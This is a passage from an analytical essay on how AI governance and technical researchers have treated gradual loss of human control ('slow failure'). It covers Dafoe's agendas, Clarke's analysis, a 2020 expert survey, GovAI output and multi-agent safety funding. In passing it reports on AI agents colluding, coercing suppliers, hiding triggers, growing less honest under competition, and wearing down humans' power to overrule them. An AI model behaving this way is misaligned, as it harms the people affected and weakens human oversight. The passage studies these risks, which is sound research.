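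Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who worked with GovAI, used the taxonomy in an assignment for doctoral students in Oxford's programme on autonomous machines, known as AIMS. These students were probably technical, since another Oxford course, *AI Safety and Alignment*, reserves its laboratory sessions for AIMS students and requires them to know Python and be able to train basic neural networks.

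### How much people wrote about each kind of risk

About a year after the essay appeared, several alignment researchers argued online about what "AI risk" should mean. One thought most listeners took it to mean an AI system pursuing goals that people did not share, and cited four people interviewed about their doubts over AI risk, all of whom had apparently understood it that way. Another participant wanted a broader meaning and quoted Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark that dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach". Zwetsloot and Dafoe were criticising that approach, and the quotation left out structure, the category they wanted to add.

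In another forum discussion, a researcher then working on nuclear war had the impression that people had written substantially less about existential risk from misuse and structure than from accidents, but was less sure that this held for smaller harms. The researcher suspected that the imbalance sustained itself because writers said they were discussing existential risk from AI and then covered only accidents, so readers either never heard of the other kinds or assumed they were minor.

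*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, gives a similar picture, describing much of the field's thinking as an effort to understand alignment and how it might fail. Shah's 2020 guess about how unevenly people divided their effort between intent alignment and structural risk is also consistent with this. But none of these people counted publications, and the nuclear researcher's impression and Shah's guess come from the same fairly small community.

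If they are right, any neglect of structural risk by technical researchers has a simpler explanation than a handoff. Many of these researchers had probably heard little about the category, so they could not have used it to pass the problem to someone else.

### The case of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Direct influence is also hard to find in the best-known recent account of slow failure, by Kulveit and colleagues. Its discussion of related work covers Christiano, Critch, Krueger and a 2015 paper by Dafoe on technological determinism, but not the 2019 essay. At least one co-author, Krueger, knew the idea well.

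They may not have needed the taxonomy, since the other works already covered the subject. In that case, Dafoe influenced research on slow failure through a paper published four years before the taxonomy. Shah and colleagues only later applied the structural label to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Official and policy taxonomies

The closest official parallel is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which closely resemble misuse, accidents and structure. The resemblance does not show that one taxonomy came from the other, because anyone who starts with misuse and accidents will soon want a third category for the remaining risks. The word "systemic" also has its own history in system safety, as Emmons's question to Krueger shows.

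The two schemes also differ in where they put slow failure. The international report places loss of control under malfunctions and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, so part 1 of Christiano's post could go in either group. Shah and colleagues put gradual loss of control under structural risk.

Other schemes have less room for structure. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts harms into six categories. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm". Integration harm sounds closest to structural risk, but CSET does not use the term "structural risk" for any of the six, even though Zwetsloot was a research fellow there when the essay appeared.

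*The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many earlier lists of risks, has an entry for people who delegate essential decisions to AI and lose skills, autonomy or meaning as a result. This covers much of slow failure, but the repository files it under human-computer interaction, next to excessive reliance on AI. That placement draws attention to how a person uses a system rather than to the competitors who make it hard to stop using it.

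The European Union's AI Act instead classifies uses of AI by how strictly to regulate them. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, uses the law's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It combines them with a scheme from MIT that records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The eight possible causes in this scheme do not include competition.

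Christiano's example of the police force would be hard to record in such a dataset. A coder could blame the AI system that hid the complaints or the chief who kept using it, but could not record that every other department was under the same pressure. The coder would also need an incident, and a slow failure may never produce one that a newspaper would report.

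## Whether governance research treated slow failure as misalignment

Governance researchers could attribute slow failure to misalignment, or to competition among people whose AI systems follow instructions. Dafoe wrote three overviews of the field between 2018 and 2022, all titled *AI Governance*. Each attributes gradual harm mainly to competition and discusses misaligned AI separately. Clarke and two colleagues instead grouped part 1 of Christiano's post with other alignment failures.

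### Value erosion in the 2018 agenda

Dafoe set out a research agenda in *AI Governance* (2018), about six months before the essay on structural risk appeared. GovAI credits the agenda with helping to define a new field.

The agenda lists four sources of catastrophe: a totalitarian state that AI makes very hard to overthrow, a war between great powers, superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values, and value erosion. In value erosion, each actor repeatedly faces the same steep trade-off between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth.

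A newspaper, for example, might value careful reporting. If its rivals publish AI-written stories within seconds, it may cut the time its reporters spend checking facts, and it may have to do so again a year later. This could happen even if its own AI system followed the editor's instructions perfectly throughout.

Dafoe introduces value erosion as something that could happen "even if we escape the previous three acute risks". Misaligned AI is one of those three, so value erosion could happen even after people had solved alignment, and by definition it is not misalignment. It is also the only gradual risk on the list, and it comes from competition. Part 1 of Christiano's post, published about seven months later, describes a gradual loss of control to misaligned systems, which doesn't fit well under either misaligned AI or value erosion as Dafoe lists them.

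The definition also requires the trade-off to be "steep". Christiano later argued that people could keep up with their rivals while spending a modest share of their returns on human ends. If he was right, the trade-off is shallow and competition would erode values very little. The agenda's introduction does not estimate how steep the trade-off is.

Value erosion also gets little space in the agenda's plan. AI safety has its own three-part chapter, and race dynamics and avoiding or ending a race have separate headings, but no heading mentions value erosion. To motivate the research, Dafoe asks readers to imagine a fast scenario, in which a leading laboratory expects to develop superhuman abilities in 6 to 24 months.

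Technical researchers also had a part in this separation. Dafoe thanks one of them, Daniel Dewey, for suggesting the clear wording of the passage on value erosion, and others, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, contributed to the agenda. Dafoe considered misaligned AI a governance problem too. He saw all four risks as harms that fall on people other than those responsible, and thought good institutions might come close to being both necessary and sufficient to deal with them. Slow failure would therefore have stayed within governance research even if it had been called misalignment.

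### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe (2020) compared three ways of imagining advanced AI. Shah responded to this essay in his newsletter.

| Perspective | What advanced AI looks like | Dangers it makes easier to see |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few agents far more capable than people | An AI agent takes control away from humans |
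| Ecology | A worldwide mixture of agents, services and companies that together outperform people | Machines displace people without a single takeover |
| General-purpose technology | A technology like steam power or electricity, which can transform society without acting like an agent | Greater inequality, cheaper surveillance and less stable nuclear deterrence |

Dafoe connects alignment mainly with the superintelligence perspective, and structural risk with the ecology perspective and especially with AI as a general-purpose technology. For example, the combustion engine made urban sprawl, fast-moving armoured warfare and climate change possible, and it is hard to find one person or group whose better behaviour would have prevented them. He wants people to consider structural risks alongside accidents and misuse.

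The ecology perspective comes closest to slow failure. One of Dafoe's examples is *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines machine agents that have displaced humans economically and compete until they live at subsistence level. Dafoe notes that no discrete event marks superintelligence's takeover. This closely matches the definition of slow failure, but he puts it under a different perspective from the one he associates with alignment.

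His definition of accidents also differs a little from the 2019 essay's. He defines them as unintended harms that an AI system's developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. A developer might repair a police system that hides crimes, then lose its contracts to a rival whose system still produces better statistics. The developer would have prevented an accident in its own product, but society would continue to lose control. This definition makes it easier to see slow failure as structural, even when some of the systems involved are misaligned.

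Dafoe discusses value erosion in the last of five examples of danger that the ecology and general-purpose perspectives help to explain. He starts with a race in which developers cut corners on safety, then argues that competition can make people sacrifice anything else that slows them down. He suggests privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as present-day examples of such sacrifices. In the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that spread might be those that lock in bad values.

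Dafoe compares this process to the rise of "greedy patterns", a phrase he takes from part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which is about influence-seeking systems. Christiano writes that machine learning, like a competitive economy or a natural ecosystem, can produce patterns that try to expand their own influence. The comparison is reasonable, since in both cases selection favours whatever spreads best. But in Christiano's account, the patterns arise inside AI systems during training, which makes them a form of misalignment, and they can end in a sudden breakdown. Dafoe thus connects value erosion with a misalignment scenario without calling it one. He does not mention part 1, whose pace is closer to that of value erosion.

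Dafoe argues that managing competition well can reduce the burden on technical safety work, and that technical progress can make competition easier to manage. The two can also help each other, for instance when engineers develop ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement. The more one expects the kinds of danger described by the ecology and general-purpose perspectives, the more he thinks researchers in safety, governance and the wider social sciences need to work together.

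### The Oxford Handbook chapter

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, returned to a list of four groups of risks: inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism; great-power war; "control, alignment, and political order"; and "value erosion from competition". Under value erosion, he cited the 2019 essay on structural risk and used the term for pressure to cut corners on safety.

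Misalignment and value erosion again have separate headings, but Dafoe now uses "alignment" much more broadly than technical researchers do. He compares the usual problem of aligning an AI agent with the old political problem of controlling corporations, armies and parties. Societies have only partly solved that problem, and their solutions sometimes fail badly. At Enron, executives used complicated accounting and colluded with the company's auditors to misrepresent its finances. US presidents, including John F. Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, have struggled to control their generals. Dafoe expects the two problems to make each other worse as AI gives some organisations more power.

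Enron closely resembles the factory that colludes with its auditors in Christiano's 2021 story. In both cases an agent can do well by looking successful to people who can't check its work. Dafoe calls this a principal-agent problem, economists' term for what goes wrong when someone acts on another's behalf with different aims or better information. With advanced AI, the agent might also be far more intelligent, so the principal might not know which questions to ask. Dafoe observes that AI researchers were doing almost all the work on this problem and thinks social scientists should join them, whereas handing slow failure to governance researchers would take AI researchers off it.

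The chapter also contains the main idea of part 1, the gap between what people can measure and what they value. Its examples are policymakers who pay too much attention to national output and social media companies that have concentrated too much on engagement. Dafoe discusses these under bias, alignment and control, and discusses competition separately, in the passages on value erosion. The chapter therefore divides slow failure in much the same way as Google DeepMind's scope decision did three years later.

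Dafoe's definitions blur that boundary, however. He says a system is misaligned when giving it more power leads to outcomes that conflict with the interests of whoever it is supposed to serve. His example is a market that allocates resources badly because some of the costs fall on outsiders. Elsewhere he describes the values lost to competition as costs of this kind. If both statements are right, value erosion is a result of a misaligned market, even when every AI system in it obeys its owner. Dafoe does not draw this conclusion. It would make slow failure a form of misalignment, but one that a tax or a treaty might correct better than a change in how engineers train AI systems.

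The chapter ends with a fuller discussion of value erosion, in which Dafoe answers a common objection that people have generally become richer and freer as technology and competition advanced, so there is little reason to expect the reverse. He replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. It may have improved after the Industrial Revolution because machines made human labour more valuable and because states grew stronger when their citizens were educated, free and supportive. AI could end both conditions if it mostly replaces workers and makes rulers less dependent on public support. Three years later, Kulveit and colleagues centred *Gradual Disempowerment* on a version of this argument.

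The argument is much less developed than the chapter's account of a fast race, for which Dafoe borrows a formal model. In a war of attrition, two rivals keep accepting greater losses until one gives up, and both suffer the losses they have accepted. In a standard version with rational players, each can expect losses equal to a third of what the prize is worth to them. Suppose a leader thinks winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. Dafoe calculates that this leader might rationally keep racing until the chance of nuclear war reached 33 per cent. He gives several reasons why a real race could be worse, including that leaders may overrate their own caution.

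Dafoe has no comparable model for value erosion. He says that the literature, like his own chapter, concentrates on catastrophic accidents, and that value erosion needs much more research. Because the erosion is gradual, people may find it easier to notice and manage, but they may also not pay enough attention in time.

### Clarke's analysis of slow failure

Clarke wrote his 2020 analysis of part 1 of Christiano's post mostly during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, and later worked at GovAI. He describes the post as a picture of what happens if people fail to solve the alignment problem, and he assumes that intent alignment has not been solved. But in a footnote he worries that the same failure could happen even if it had been. He leaves that possibility for another time, so his analysis does not show that misalignment is necessary for slow failure.

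Clarke mainly asks why people could not regain control after noticing that something was wrong. One reason is that they might depend on the technology causing the problem. If researchers found that using electricity would make the distant future worse, he expects others would try to modify the grid or discredit the study long before anyone gave up electricity. Dependence on AI could be deeper, because a society whose doctors and lawyers were mostly AI systems would probably close many of the schools that train human ones.

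He looks for evidence in three historical cases. Companies kept burning fossil fuels because those that stopped would have lost business, and some spent heavily on lobbying against climate laws. Farming may have made people less healthy, but it supported larger populations, which displaced hunter-gatherers. Later generations could not easily return to hunting and gathering because there were too many of them and they had lost many of the necessary skills.

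Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand the closest case to part 1. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and at first the Māori gained economically. But the land sales allowed more settlers to come. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Rohin Shah thought the case fit surprisingly well.

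These cases support Clarke's view that people can get stuck, but they are much weaker evidence about misalignment. None involved a machine that learned the wrong goal. The Māori lost control to people with different aims, whom they had not designed and could not retrain. The tribes' need for guns is a clear example of competition. The evidence would fit equally well in a paper on structural risk.

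Clarke's example of a police performance system is more relevant to misaligned goals. CompStat tracks crime and police activity in US cities, and its figures influence officers' pay and promotion. Cities at first became much safer, but officers then began to misreport crimes. New York's reported crime rate was down by 80 per cent one year, but officers interviewed said the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure to meet targets left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. The harm from a crude measure can vary, however. Clarke adds that academics' need to publish also distorts their work, but much valuable research still gets done.

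The harm from an AI system would also depend on how far ahead it plans. A police system that tries to minimise complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to run a long publicity campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. A more general system might run such a campaign, or cut funding for research into better AI goals. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy argued that companies and states would have strong incentives to build more general systems because long-term planning is so profitable. She called this a tragedy of the commons, since each builder gains in the short term and everyone loses in the end. Kosoy generally regarded such scenarios as ordinary misalignment, but here she used competition to explain why people would use misaligned systems at all.

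Clarke thought people other than engineers could also respond. He recommended building institutions that would react well to early, smaller failures, and developing a clear literature on what those failures might look like. This is difficult because if AI changes society very quickly, the first warning may come too late, and if the change is slow, people may ignore the warnings, as they did with climate change.

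In later work with Sammy Martin on takeover scenarios, Clarke treated misalignment as a matter of degree, based on how far the goals that people use to train AI systems are from what people want. In part 1, those goals reflect a rich mixture of measurements and human judgements, so life still looks fairly good. In Critch's Production Web, companies train their systems to maximise output and hardly consider human approval. Clarke and Martin therefore counted the Production Web as a worse alignment failure than part 1, although Critch had written it to draw attention to processes that do not depend on any one agent. They still thought competition was probably needed to explain why people would keep using such systems despite warnings.

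### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett also surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance about how likely they thought slow failure was, and 75 replied. They published a summary as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the chance that each of five scenarios was responsible.

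| Scenario | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Part 2 of Christiano's post | Several AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically |
| Part 1 of Christiano's post | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
| War | Developments in AI lead to or worsen a catastrophic war between humans |
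| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes catastrophe outside such a war |

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one person who gave it 70 per cent or more. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

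Clarke, Carlier and Schuett grouped the first three scenarios as concerns about powerful, misaligned AI systems taking control of the future. They added each respondent's estimates for the three and found a median total of 50 per cent. This is higher than the sum of the three separate medians because the size of the highest estimates does not affect a median, but it does raise the totals of the respondents who gave them.

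The grouping is good evidence of how the three researchers who ran the survey thought about slow failure. All three worked on governance, and Carlier and Schuett later co-wrote a GovAI paper on how to regulate advanced AI. But the researchers did not ask respondents whether they regarded part 1 as misalignment. A respondent could have given it a high probability because they expected competition to force companies to use crude goals.

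The survey also had no separate option for a slow failure in which every AI system serves its owner well. Value erosion could only have gone under "other", along with anything else the five scenarios missed. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had not been described publicly at the time. Because the figure for "other" was high, concern about slow failure may have been greater than the figure for part 1 shows, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

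The published summary does not separate governance researchers from technical ones. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander discussed an unpublished paper with fuller results. He reported that people in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried slightly more about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. He estimated the difference from graphs at roughly 10 per cent against 15 per cent. If this pattern holds for part 1, technical researchers took slow failure slightly more seriously than governance researchers did, but he gave no separate figures for it.

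### What GovAI published

The publications of GovAI, which Dafoe founded, roughly indicate how much attention it later gave to slow failure. The table covers the works described in the research overviews of GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). For 2026, it covers five short analyses dated that year on GovAI's website and three other pieces featured on the site's home page.

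Each work counts once, under GovAI's heading if that heading names a subject, and otherwise under the subject of its title or summary. "Company practice" includes GovAI's work on risk management, and "misuse" includes its work on biological threats. A work counts as "slow failure" only if its main subject is a gradual loss of human control or influence.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
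| Company practice | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Regulation | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| AI agents | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| International agreements and trade | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Economics and work | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Compute (chips and data centres) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Misuse | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| War | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **22** | **8** |

The table lists no work on slow failure in any of the three years. Nor is there any among the 31 short analyses that GovAI lists from 2021 to 2026, some of which are also in the table. War is missing from the table too, although Dafoe included it in both of his lists of catastrophic risks. These selections do not cover everything GovAI published, so they could omit a paper on either subject. The sorting rule also affects some rows. For example, GovAI put a study of computing thresholds under regulation, which makes compute look less important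 than it was.

Several of the works cover competition or human influence but not slow failure. One 2025 paper examines AI companies' policies of assessing their risks relative to competitors, and raises concerns about rules that let a company weaken its safeguards because of what a rival has released. This is structural risk in almost exactly the 2019 sense, but the danger is that companies will release an unsafe model. A 2024 paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, is about how society can avoid, withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI. Its examples include failures to control AI, election interference and cyberterrorism.

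The agent research is closer to Critch and Krueger's technical questions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by researchers from GovAI and elsewhere, points out that even if an agent is aligned, the people it deals with have no assurance that anyone will be accountable if its user tells it to break the law. The paper proposes shared systems outside the agents, such as a way to link each agent to its user. These systems might help people keep some control over an economy full of agents, but the paper presents them mainly as ways to make agents useful, trace their actions and remedy harm.

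GovAI's economic research bears on Dafoe's question of whether AI will replace workers or make them more valuable. One team estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17 per cent of the tasks done by a US company's workforce, or 47 per cent if companies partly built the models into other software. In another team's randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the legal tasks tested. Dafoe thinks this kind of increase in the productivity of human work may have protected people since the Industrial Revolution. Neither result shows how long AI will keep making workers more productive, or what will happen to their political influence if it stops.

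The lack of work on slow failure may reflect GovAI's purpose more than any theory about misalignment. Its stated mission is to help decision-makers, and in 2025 companies and governments increasingly asked its researchers for policy advice. Regulators writing rules about chemical and biological risks need answers soon, while few officials have to decide soon what to do about the gradual loss of human control. GovAI's research team also had only 17 people in 2025, up from 11, which limited the topics it could cover.

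Written work may also be a poor measure of what a governance organisation does. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe guessed that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than written work, such as training people and building relationships with those in power. He put the share for AI safety research at a little over half. A GovAI researcher could be advising officials about slow failure without having published a paper on it, though the research overviews in the annual reports give no sign of this.

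### Gradual disempowerment since 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* gave governance researchers a new reason to study slow failure by presenting it as a problem that would remain after alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that nobody knows what to do next even if the technical work fully succeeds. GovAI does not seem to have taken up the question, since none of its 2025 or 2026 works in the table is mainly about gradual disempowerment.

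A piece on GovAI's home page in late 2026 describes almost the reverse of slow failure, an intelligence explosion in which AI compresses years of progress into months and makes oversight and control urgent problems. Another new project measures how well workers in different occupations could adapt to AI. That could help people who lose their jobs, but it treats job loss more as an individual's problem than as a loss of human bargaining power.

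The same pattern appears at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), which lists ten publications with complete titles from February to November 2026. The titles cover subjects such as financing, the role of investors and the governance of computing power, but none refers to slow failure or gradual disempowerment. *Agentic Inequality* may come closest. Three others concern the inner workings of AI models or technical ways to verify chips and data centres, so AIGI did publish technical work.

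Sahoo took up the institutional account while a fellow of a Cambridge mentoring programme for alignment researchers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments' habit of attending to visible crises before invisible structural risks is a cause of irreversible disempowerment. The paper describes AI systems changing how institutions make decisions, so that people gradually lose any meaningful part in allocating resources. Dafoe had warned in 2022 that value erosion might be too slow to attract enough attention, and Sahoo treats that lack of attention as part of how disempowerment happens.

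## Technical work on slow failure before and since 2025

While Dafoe was writing about value erosion as a governance researcher, he also helped start a technical field called cooperative AI. Its researchers study how AI systems and people can find arrangements that leave all of them better off. Before 2025, cooperative AI was the clearest case of AI researchers working on problems that arise between systems, even when no single system is at fault.

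### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) set out the programme. Dafoe was then at GovAI, and all seven of his co-authors worked at DeepMind. They wrote a first draft in August 2019, six months after the essay on structural risk. This suggests that Dafoe did not want to leave structural problems to social scientists.

The paper is about situations in which everyone could do better, but only by cooperating. In one example, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car would make room if it knew that the first would cross its lane without staying in it, but the first cannot promise this credibly. Dafoe and colleagues argue that the cars need to understand each other's goals, communicate, and commit to a deal. The cars may also need institutions, such as a navigation app that guides all the drivers towards routes that suit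 them better as a group.

The boards in Critch's story of automated companies have much the same problem. Each would keep meeting its automated chief executive if it were sure its rivals would do so too. A reliable way for companies to commit to those meetings would help prevent slow failure, but intent alignment would not automatically provide one.

Researchers can measure some of these skills with games. Entrants in a 2023 contest built agents that had to bargain, coordinate and keep agreements with partners they had never met. The contest used Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error, and drew 672 entries from 117 teams. A high score means that an agent works well with strangers, but its cooperation may not benefit anyone outside the game.

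Dafoe and colleagues discuss how the ability to cooperate can cause harm. Companies that cooperate to keep prices high gain at their customers' expense, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Dafoe has since warned that AI systems might cooperate so much better with each other than with people that people get left out of trade and decision-making. If so, progress in cooperative AI could speed up slow failure.

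He has also questioned the hope, similar to the shortcut Kosoy proposed, that advanced AI will become good enough at cooperation to solve these problems without special effort. People can often predict each other because they have similar backgrounds and a fairly limited range of goals, but AI systems may have much less in common. Letting a rival inspect a system's inner workings might not help either, because the developer could have hidden a trigger that completely changes the system's behaviour. This is a problem for Critch's hope that interpretability would make agreements easier to reach.

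### The Cooperative AI Foundation

In 2021 Dafoe and others founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Its website lists 11 staff. Its trustees include Dafoe, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Google DeepMind's Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper.

By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 research grants totaling about $3.1 million. The two largest were $500,000 each. One helped set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for the game theory of advanced AI agents, and the other paid for research at Stanford on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. A $450,000 project tests how language models negotiate and deceive. Another, for about $294,000, examines whether self-interested agents develop norms for sharing a limited resource.

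None of the 12 projects is mainly about people losing influence, but some could help. A Harvard team received about $233,000 to design AI systems that serve a group whose members disagree. One of its methods multiplies everyone's benefits together and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose one plan gives two people benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. Both add up to 10, but the products are 9 and 25, so the system picks the equal one. A method like this tends to reject plans that leave anyone with almost nothing, which is useful in an economy where some people have lost their bargaining power, but someone would still have to make powerful companies use it.

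Later grants funded research on more troubling behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave £74,344 to a study of how AI agents might acquire goals such as spite, and 639,830 Swedish kronor to a researcher in Uppsala who is developing ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others.

According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship rules generally exclude work on aligning one AI agent with one person. They also do not necessarily cover helping people cooperate to build AI, which is a large part of AI governance. The foundation therefore pays for technical work in the gap that Critch and Krueger described in their 2020 agenda. It still has ties to alignment researchers. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes how it pays for places on MATS and PIBBSS, two programmes that train new researchers. One PIBBSS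 fellow, mentored by a co-author of the 2020 paper, studied when stable norms of cooperation emerge among language models that repeatedly play economic games.

### How the money compares

The foundation is small. If it spread its $15 million evenly over its first five years, it would have $3 million a year for staff, events and research. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, reports that the foundation's new grants in 2024 totalled £657,000. That year it also chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants and ran a second contest, which drew 878 entries.

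A matching figure for intent alignment is hard to find, partly because companies do much of that research themselves. The closest comparison is between two calls for proposals in 2026, both involving the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. One was for research on trustworthy AI, which includes intent alignment and other risks of advanced AI systems, and the other was for research on many interacting agents.

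| Call for proposals | Smaller awards | Larger awards |
|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million | $1 million to $5 million or more |
| Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World | Up to $300,000 | $300,000 to $1 million |

The first row comes from Granted AI. The second call has a total budget of at most $10 million, and one large award under the first call could equal half of that. This fits Shah's guess that intent alignment received far more effort than structural risk, but two calls in one year are too few to establish how large the gap was.

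The Cooperative AI Foundation was still active in late 2026. Its blog covers a summer school, a fellowship in Africa and a memo on governing groups of agents, all from that year. Its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, was due to start in October. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had grown from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). The foundation's advertisement for the job, *Chief Executive Officer*, asked for someone who could diversify its funding. It also warned that the foundation's basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to change because advanced agents were arriving much sooner than expected.

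### Groups of agents since 2025

In February 2025 the foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, like two people who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Agents with different goals may end up in conflict. Agents may also cooperate when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

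Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent is not enough, because loyal agents can still fight if their owners have opposing interests. Christiano had already accepted that aligned agents could fight wars. Hammond and colleagues challenge his view more seriously when they claim that a group of harmless agents can develop goals or abilities that no member has, in which case checking each agent for faults would miss the danger.

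Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely. The one closest to slow failure is selection pressure, meaning that the people who train, buy and use agents may favour bad behaviour without intending to. A company might keep whichever purchasing agent gets the lowest prices and never learn that it does so by threatening small suppliers. They recommend testing agents in groups and simulating selection over time. The co-authors include Jan Kulveit and Alan Chan of GovAI, so the report brings together people from all three groups in this debate.

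*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to contain such groups. It starts from the idea that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with different skills. One agent might find data, a second analyse it and a third write the software to act on it, so that together they could do what none could do alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this ability. Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade with one another inside controlled markets, where people could audit transactions, track each agent's reputation and step in if something went wrong.

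*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes these markets as sandbox economies and sorts them by whether people design them deliberately or they emerge by themselves, and by whether their boundary with the human economy is closed or open. If the economy emerges by itself and the boundary is fully open, AI agents are taking part in the ordinary economy. This is the default, and it is also how Critch's Production Web begins.

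A closed boundary would protect people only as long as companies chose to keep it closed. Agents that trade only with each other earn nothing from human customers, so their owners would have good reason to open the market to them, especially if a rival already had. The proposal gives regulators a specific requirement to impose, but companies would still face competitive pressure to open the market.

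In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency, offered up to $10 million for technical research on large groups of agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) calls for realistic test environments, a science of how networks of agents behave, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control agents already in use. Just over a year earlier, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had left structural risks out of their technical plan.

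Dafoe had raised the problem that the market will pay for some safety research but not the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, addresses this by asking applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problems they propose to work on. It also excludes research aimed at promoting a particular policy or law. The funders thus treat some problems between AI systems as needing engineers whom no company would otherwise pay.

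It is less clear whether the call covers slow failure. In its announcement, Google DeepMind emphasises abilities that emerge suddenly and asks whether agents could cause an unpredictable flurry of economic activity. That sounds more like the flash crash of 2010 than like people losing influence over decades. A proposal to measure human influence might fit under monitoring and control, but the funders did not explicitly ask for one. They planned to announce the winners in the autumn of 2026.

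### Attempts to define gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues explicitly asked for technical research on human influence. But the six authors worked at several organisations, including the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, ARIA and the University of Toronto, so no single institution was responsible for following up on the paper.

More than a year later, researchers were still trying to define gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it clearly. Under gradual disempowerment, an army might still have an officer approve every target long after officers had stopped questioning the system's choices. With a clear definition, researchers would know what to record as they followed a military unit for years, and could look for a decline in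 human oversight before it became irreversible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) complicates the debate over whether competition or misaligned goals would cause people to lose their influence. It derives the same loss for a single agent that has no competitors, pursues no misaligned goal and has to protect human welfare. People's power to overrule the agent hinders it whatever it is trying to do. Weakening that power, however, barely lowers a measure of welfare, because people can be healthy and comfortable without it. An AI system that runs a care home might look after the residents very well while making its decisions harder and harder to reverse.

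This would mean that ending competition is not enough to keep people in control. But Christiano could fairly reply that such a system is misaligned in his sense. Most people want the power to overrule a machine, and a system that was trying to do what they wanted would let them keep it. The argument is better evidence against giving AI systems a fixed measure of welfare to pursue than against intent alignment.

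### Models that compete for customers, votes and attention

Two experiments since 2025 offer more direct evidence. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Moloch is Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

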